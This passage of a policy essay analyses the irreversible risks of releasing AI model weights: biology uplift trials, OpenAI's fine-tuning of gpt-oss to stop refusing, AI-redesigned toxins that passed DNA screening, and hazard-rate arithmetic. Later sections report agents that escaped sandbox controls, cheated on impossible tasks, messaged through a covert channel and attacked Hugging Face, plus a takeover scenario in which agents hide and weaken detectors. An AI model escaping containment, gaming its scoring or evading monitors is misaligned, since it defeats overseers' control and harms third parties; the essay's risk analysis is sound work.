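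In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyse the participants' conversations and conclude that bad advice held them back, as well as inexperience. They find that newer models give better advice, including on the choice of DNA pieces, which the 2025 models got wrong. If they are right, some of the gap between written and laboratory results came from weaknesses that developers have since fixed. Nobody can tell how much until someone repeats the trial with current models.

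In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, go further and argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the weapons programmes that struggled for years despite having trained staff, although those programmes mostly wanted reliable military weapons.

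Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they ask better questions and can recognise wrong answers. A trial of complete beginners could therefore miss the first group to gain dangerous abilities from a released model.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial showed that AI made success five times as likely. These are opinions about an event with few precedents, but a doubled chance of a pandemic would be very serious.

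### How OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025, before most of these results were available, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It expected that some users would remove the safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could retrain the model to reach its "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

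In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI acted as attackers trying to misuse the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. They assumed an adversary with skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, then trained it on biology problems and taught it to search the web for answers.

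A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged that its closed model o3 fell below this level, so Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of their biology tests and lower on the others. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training.

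For the second question, they compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. On most tests, at least one of these already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. The retrained version generally scored best, but Wallace and colleagues had not similarly retrained the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

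A marginal-risk argument can justify an irreversible step such as releasing a model for download. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as useful, withholding another protects almost nobody and denies the world the benefits of the withheld model. The Chinese models were already in circulation, so OpenAI would have gained little by delaying its release to keep its options open.

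The argument depends on the developer's baseline, which includes every open-weight model that others have released, even any that should never have been released. Wallace and colleagues accept that the risks of successive releases can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned, and therefore recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well. OpenAI's first question was about absolute danger, so a dangerous result would have counted against gpt-oss even if every rival had been equally dangerous.

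Reflection AI's safety framework gives much less weight to absolute danger. The company rated Beam "Limited" because the model did not materially expand the threats beyond those from comparable open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison. A typical expert scores below 31%. But four of the other models scored 60% or more, so by this standard Beam added almost nothing. By the same reasoning, Beam would still have been rated "Limited" if all five models had been able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

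### Flu, horsepox and the limits of withholding a paper

Biologists faced the problem of irreversible publication long before AI developers did. In 2011, a Dutch team and an American team each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US government advisory board recommended publishing the results without the details needed to repeat them. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people with a good reason to have them. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full in 2012.

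In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had built the horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Critics said that the paper would help somebody make smallpox, which no longer exists outside two secure laboratories. The team replied that scientists already knew such work was possible and that its virus might lead to a better vaccine. News of the success, which was itself what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, had appeared months before the paper, so a journal could have withheld the method but not the fact that it worked.

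AI has since made journals even less effective as gatekeepers. In August 2026, McPhillips (2026) reported in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* on researchers who had used an AI model to write complete viral genomes. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. *Science* had just published the paper, but a draft had been publicly available online since September 2025. The blogger eukaryote (2026) argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the model had largely learned to imitate one well-known virus, but still wants such research to stop before it produces something truly new.

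### A flaw in the screening of DNA orders

Most people who want a long piece of DNA order it from a company. Many of these companies compare orders with lists of dangerous genes and investigate any matches. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call this step a key choke point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical object.

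In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker found a weakness in how DNA companies screen orders. They used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin and sent the new versions to four companies. Nearly all the new versions passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025). When the researchers brought a paper on this to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

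The researchers kept the finding confidential while they worked with the companies on a fix. By the time *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science* in October 2025, companies had already installed better screening software. The new software caught 97% of the sequences that seemed most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. Nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would work, because the researchers only predicted this by computer.

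Wittmann and his co-authors published the general result but not the most sensitive data and code. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds these and gives them to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked, a kind of arrangement that the H5N1 papers lacked.

The case shows that scientists can disclose a dangerous finding without publishing all of it, and that fixing the flaw first can remove much of the finding's value for misuse. But anyone can now read that AI-designed sequences once passed the screening and that a few still do, and this knowledge can't be withdrawn. Wittmann and colleagues note that the design software they used is open source, so a capable group could repeat much of the work without requesting the restricted data.

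General-purpose models are also beginning to do this kind of work. In one of Reflection AI's tests, models tried to redesign ten sequences to get past screening software, and a panel of three AI models graded the attempts. Kimi K3's average score was 46% and Beam's was 28%. Nobody ordered any DNA, and commercial screening may be stronger than the software in the test. But anyone can download both models, and both got these scores without the restricted data.

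The approach also worked because a few companies controlled the system with the flaw and could repair it quietly. Nobody could have repaired human susceptibility to flu before the H5N1 papers came out. Screening also has gaps. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, so no company checks the order. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encourages the makers of such equipment to screen their customers instead. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert says that screening software looks for known dangers, and that it is a significant challenge to predict which newly invented proteins would be dangerous.

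A developer can divide a model into public and restricted parts only before it publishes the complete weights.

### How long biological defences take

The screening repair took about two years from the discovery to the paper, and it was one of the easier defences to improve because it mostly required new software. Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine, helped by years of work on related viruses. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer outside China received an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain authorised a vaccine that December, less than eleven months after the genome appeared. But fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

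Stockpiles can be ready sooner, but only if someone has paid for them. Early in the pandemic, the US national stockpile held about 12 million of the close-fitting masks that protect best against airborne disease. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require up to 3.5 billion.

Open-weight models follow much faster than this. On general tests they have matched the best closed models after about four months on average, and in hacking after four to seven months. The lag seems similar on written biology tests. OpenAI released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, and the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on a set of four tests from SecureBio.

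Suppose a closed model gains the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, open-weight models can do the same four months later, and adequate defences take three years to build from the day the ability first appears. The world would be exposed for 32 months if the closed model's weights never leaked, and for 36 months if they leaked on the first day. Preventing the leak would be well worth the effort, but most of the danger would come from the later open-weight releases. One developer's caution therefore achieves less in biology than it might in computer security, where four months may be enough to repair many of the worst flaws. An agreement among all the leading developers to withhold such models could achieve far more.

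The difference is even greater for vaccines against an unknown pathogen, because however early the model appears, researchers can't start work on them until someone has made the pathogen and people have fallen ill. Before then, governments can build defences that work against many diseases, such as masks, clean indoor air, spare vaccine factories and systems that detect unusual infections early.

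Uplift trials are meant to show governments when preparing defences becomes urgent, but laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results nearly eight months later, about twice the average lag between closed and open-weight models. Zhang's work on threat actors quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out its model Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. By June, an open-weight model had matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. If biological capabilities spread on the same schedule, a government that waits for a laboratory trial to show a large effect will start preparing after people can download a model with the same ability.

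## When a permanent release could lead to an unrecoverable catastrophe

LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023 and nobody can recall them, but humanity's prospects are no worse as a result. A permanent release is not in itself an unrecoverable catastrophe. People can live with a dangerous condition for a long time if they keep the risk low, as they have with nuclear weapons since 1945. A permanent release is as serious as an unrecoverable catastrophe only to the extent that it makes one more likely, which depends on how the danger changes while the copies exist.

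### Adding up the risk over time

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If the hazard is h₁ in the first year after a release, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of a catastrophe within T years is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

When the yearly hazards are small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−H), where H is their sum.

Nobody has measured the hazard from any AI release, so these numbers are only illustrations. Suppose a released model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If that chance never changes, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If defences instead cut the yearly chance by 20% each year, to 0.8% in the second year and 0.64% in the third, the yearly chances add up to no more than 1% / 0.2, or 5%. The total chance of a catastrophe is then at most about 4.9%, however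 long copies of the model survive.

Defences might also improve for a while and then stop helping. Suppose they cannot push the hazard below some floor f, and each year they close a fifth of the remaining gap. The hazard in year t is then

f + (1% − f) × 0.8^(t − 1).

If f is above zero, the sum grows without limit and the chance of a catastrophe approaches certainty, though this may take thousands of years.

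| Yearly hazard | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 20% a year | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Starts at 1% and falls towards a floor of 0.1% | 13.5% | 65% |
| Stays at 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

People who call a dangerous release a permanent loss assume that the hazard stays constant or levels off at a high value, because they expect that some holders will always be malicious and some targets always exposed. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan assume that the hazard falls as society adapts. Those who think information alone is not a capability assume that the hazard starts low, as in the last row. Even a hazard of 0.01% a year adds up eventually, but it gives people centuries to find a better defence.

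The hazard could also rise at first, as people retrain the model and hardware gets cheaper. If it doubled twice, from 1% to 2% to 4%, and then fell by 20% a year, the total chance of catastrophe would be 21%, compared with 4.9% if the hazard started at 1% and fell from the start. The total risk therefore depends heavily on the first few years, even if defenders eventually win.

These totals describe the danger from wide access, and a leak may be responsible for only part of it. Suppose defences are already improving on a schedule the leak does not affect, and a rival would have published an equivalent model six months later. The leak then adds six months of exposure at 1% a year, which raises the total from 4.4% to 4.9%. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes computer security in similar terms, as a brief "defender's window" before offensive abilities become widely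 available.

If defenders start work only when a model becomes public, an early leak also makes them start early, so the total risk is 4.9% with or without the leak. But if governments had stopped everyone else from building an equivalent model, the leak would account for the whole 4.9%, or the whole 63% if the hazard never fell.

### How many misuse disasters would be unrecoverable

A leak could lead to the worst outcomes most directly if one person or group used the model to cause a catastrophe. Many disasters would count as catastrophic under the rules AI companies follow, but very few would be unrecoverable.

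OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. NotPetya cost ten times that much, and the companies it hit were soon operating again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy for the most serious risks, sets a higher bar, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is far higher, at about 1.2 billion deaths, and humanity might recover even from that.

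History suggests that societies can recover from enormous losses. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years, or 0.2% of the world's population. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans within a few years, and Europe's population took roughly two centuries to recover. A modern economy might not recover from something worse, because it depends on power grids and supply chains that medieval farmers did not need. Still, an unrecoverable attack would probably have to kill nearly everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild.

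A hacker is unlikely to cause an unrecoverable catastrophe directly, because people can replace computers and repair power stations. OpenAI's framework mentions attacks on military systems, which might contribute to a nuclear war, but other people would have to make disastrous decisions too. A biological attack could cause such a catastrophe more directly. At the framework's highest level of biological danger, a model could help an expert develop a new threat as serious as the worst known agents, which OpenAI expects could cause millions of deaths. That would still be far from unrecoverable, so the attacker would need something much worse than known diseases. Trials with novices provide little evidence about this danger, because experts are more likely to develop such a weapon.

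If the 1% hazard in the earlier example refers to disasters that meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and one in a hundred of these would be unrecoverable, the hazard of an unrecoverable catastrophe is only 0.01% a year, or 1% over a century. The other disasters would be terrible, but people would survive to learn from them, which would be impossible after a failed critical try. A survivable disaster could still make the next one more dangerous, for instance by exhausting hospitals or turning governments against each other.

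### A misaligned model that nobody can switch off

A released model could also cause harm that none of its users intended if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not want. While the developer holds the only copies, it can stop the model, as OpenAI had to do in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with many of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the breach as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions.

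The agents attacked Hugging Face for a trivial goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that many of the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had received impossible problems. They looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a system they were supposed to use only for installing software. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their answers. The direct harm was also limited, and Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the safety laws of California, Illinois and New York.

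Agents found a way onto the internet during training in May. OpenAI repaired the software they had exploited, but the agents regained access on 8 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company stopped the hacking tests that day. By 23 July it had shut down the internal research model that was mainly involved, along with closely related models, and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in light use, so finding every version on computers it controlled took nine days.

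If somebody, or the agents themselves, had copied the weights out, none of these steps would have affected the outside copies. Other defences would still have worked. Hugging Face's staff and security agents detected and stopped the intruders on the company's systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it first disclosed the incident, and they could have done that wherever the model was running. But they could not have stopped the model from trying to break into another company the next day.

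Outside copies would also have lacked protections that are not part of the weights. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Someone with a stolen copy might leave these out even if they meant no harm. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but someone with a stolen copy might not monitor the model at all.

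Much of the response to the incident has focused on controlling the developer's own copies of its models. By November, OpenAI could halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the US Congress, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). Both measures would help in a repeat of July's incident, but they wouldn't work on copies that somebody else holds.

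An outside copy would still need computers to run on. Operating hundreds of agents takes many expensive chips, which the model or its users would have to rent, steal or hijack, and a cloud company that noticed could cut them off. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reserves the highest tier of loss-of-control risk for models that could, among other things, gain resources and expand against active countermeasures. A model below that tier would probably last only as long as someone chose to run it or failed to notice it, but one in that tier might keep finding new computers. People could then be unable to stop it even if they all wanted to.

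As with a leaked hacking model, defenders would gain an advantage over time by building stronger models, which could hunt for the escaped one. They could lose that advantage if the escaped model was good enough at AI research to improve itself. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger because self-improving models could speed up AI progress in ways that are hard to follow and may be impossible to remedy. The model would need a lot of computing power to improve itself, which is another reason to monitor large groups of chips.

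AI agents that stay inside an AI company may be more dangerous than a leak. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives a personal view in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In her scenario, the agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, recruit newer models as they arrive and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents gain control of its research, at a time when governments and armies may depend on its products.

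Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, and she considers the later steps toward real power plausible. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, so the incident is better evidence for the first step than for the later ones. If she is right, agents have good reasons to stay inside the company, because a copy outside would have far fewer chips and no access to newer models. Preventing leaks would then remove only one of the ways a misaligned model could escape control.

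Dangerous capabilities may also spread without a leak. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon reach abilities like those in the July incident. Their developers may train them to behave better, but anyone can retrain them, and nobody will be able to recall a version that behaves badly.

### How one release can weaken safeguards elsewhere

A release can also make closed models more dangerous by giving other developers a reason to relax their precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for this in a section on marginal risk.

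Normally, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level of danger in biology, hacking or self-improvement, and for a model at the Critical level it also needs them during development. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

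Withholding help that people can already download protects almost nobody, which is a sensible reason for the clause. OpenAI relied on a similar reason for gpt-oss. The public announcement also lets outsiders object.

The requirement to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's hardly constrains OpenAI when the rival has published its weights, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective. OpenAI's judgement about overall risk is then the only real limit. A company could make the same judgement repeatedly, so small increases in risk could compound, as they can over successive releases.

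OpenAI's clause is about rivals that develop or release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so it may not cover a careful rival whose model is stolen. But OpenAI's advisers also consider the risk from other companies' deployed models whenever they judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. If criminals offered a stolen model to the public, OpenAI could reasonably count it as part of that existing risk.

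For the High level in biology, OpenAI's framework limits this kind of drift by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a rival's release can change the safeguards OpenAI's model needs, but cannot make the model count as less dangerous. Reflection AI, by contrast, compared Beam with the open-weight models of 2026, so its baseline rises with every release.

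OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical in hacking. It had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. That announcement of the revision does not mention the marginal-risk clause. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has no matching exception in its rules for accepting risks, which require OpenAI to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do.

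Anthropic adopted such a clause before OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

A company that weakens the safeguards on a closed model can strengthen them again. But if it publishes weights under the weaker standard, the change is permanent in effect, because the release becomes part of the baseline for everyone else.

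### Whether a leak is "instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's framework also includes a test similar to asking whether a leak is unrecoverable. The company tracks a capability most closely only if its risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, the harm must be severe, and people must have been unable to cause it in that way with earlier tools. Finally, the outcome must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the severe harm is felt immediately or is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

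OpenAI designed these criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, not for classifying leaks. A leak clearly doesn't meet the "instantaneous" half of the last one, because copying a file doesn't itself kill anyone. Any severe harm would come later.

The "irremediable" half of OpenAI's definition is harder to apply. No one can regain control of the copies, but the definition concerns severe harm, which is not inevitable while people can repair software, develop vaccines or catch attackers. If the annual chance of a catastrophe starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year, there is about a 95% chance that it never happens. Such a leak does not meet the definition, even though the copies last forever. If the annual chance never drops below some level above zero, a catastrophe becomes inevitable given enough time, and the leak arguably meets the definition.

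Most leaks of AI models that can hack computer systems probably would not lead to an unrecoverable catastrophe, because defenders can find and repair the flaws that a given model could exploit. A leaked model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen could more plausibly lead to one, since adequate defences may take years to build. Even if people eventually build them, they might have no feasible way to make the world safe again until then.

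### Many small hazards

Counting every irreversible release as catastrophic would make the category useless, because people take irreversible steps all the time, such as publishing almost any scientific paper. LLaMA, StyleGAN and the horsepox paper would appear on the same list as human extinction, and a developer that had to guard against all of them equally would have less attention for the worst. OpenAI similarly says that it set a high threshold for severe harm to keep attention proportionate to the size of the risk. Unnecessary caution also has drawbacks, as the two-period example showed for a model that is very likely to be safe.

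Small hazards add up across releases. If a hundred releases each create a constant hazard of 0.01% a year, each one alone has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe within a century, and a developer that examined any one of them would find little to worry about. Together they create a hazard of 1% a year, which amounts to a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

This calculation assumes that every release adds something new, which is often false. Two models that help with the same attack in the same way are barely more dangerous than one, and most of the 6,500 modified models on Hugging Face probably add almost nothing to the models they came from. The sum should include only the danger each release adds beyond earlier releases.

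The risk from repeated releases can also add up, even when defenders deal successfully with each one. Suppose a new model appears every year with a new dangerous ability, creating a hazard of 0.1% a year that defences then cut by 20% annually. Each model has only a 0.5% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. But new models arrive before the old hazards have disappeared, so the total hazard rises towards 0.5% a year and stays there, which has the same effect as a permanent floor. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is 38%.

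Defenders can avoid this only by making later releases less dangerous from the start. If each new model began with a hazard 20% lower than the last, the chance of catastrophe over all time would fall to about 2.5%. Clean indoor air, stockpiled masks and automatic software updates can lower the starting hazard because they also protect people against models that nobody has built yet. Patching a single flaw does not, because the next model may find a different one.
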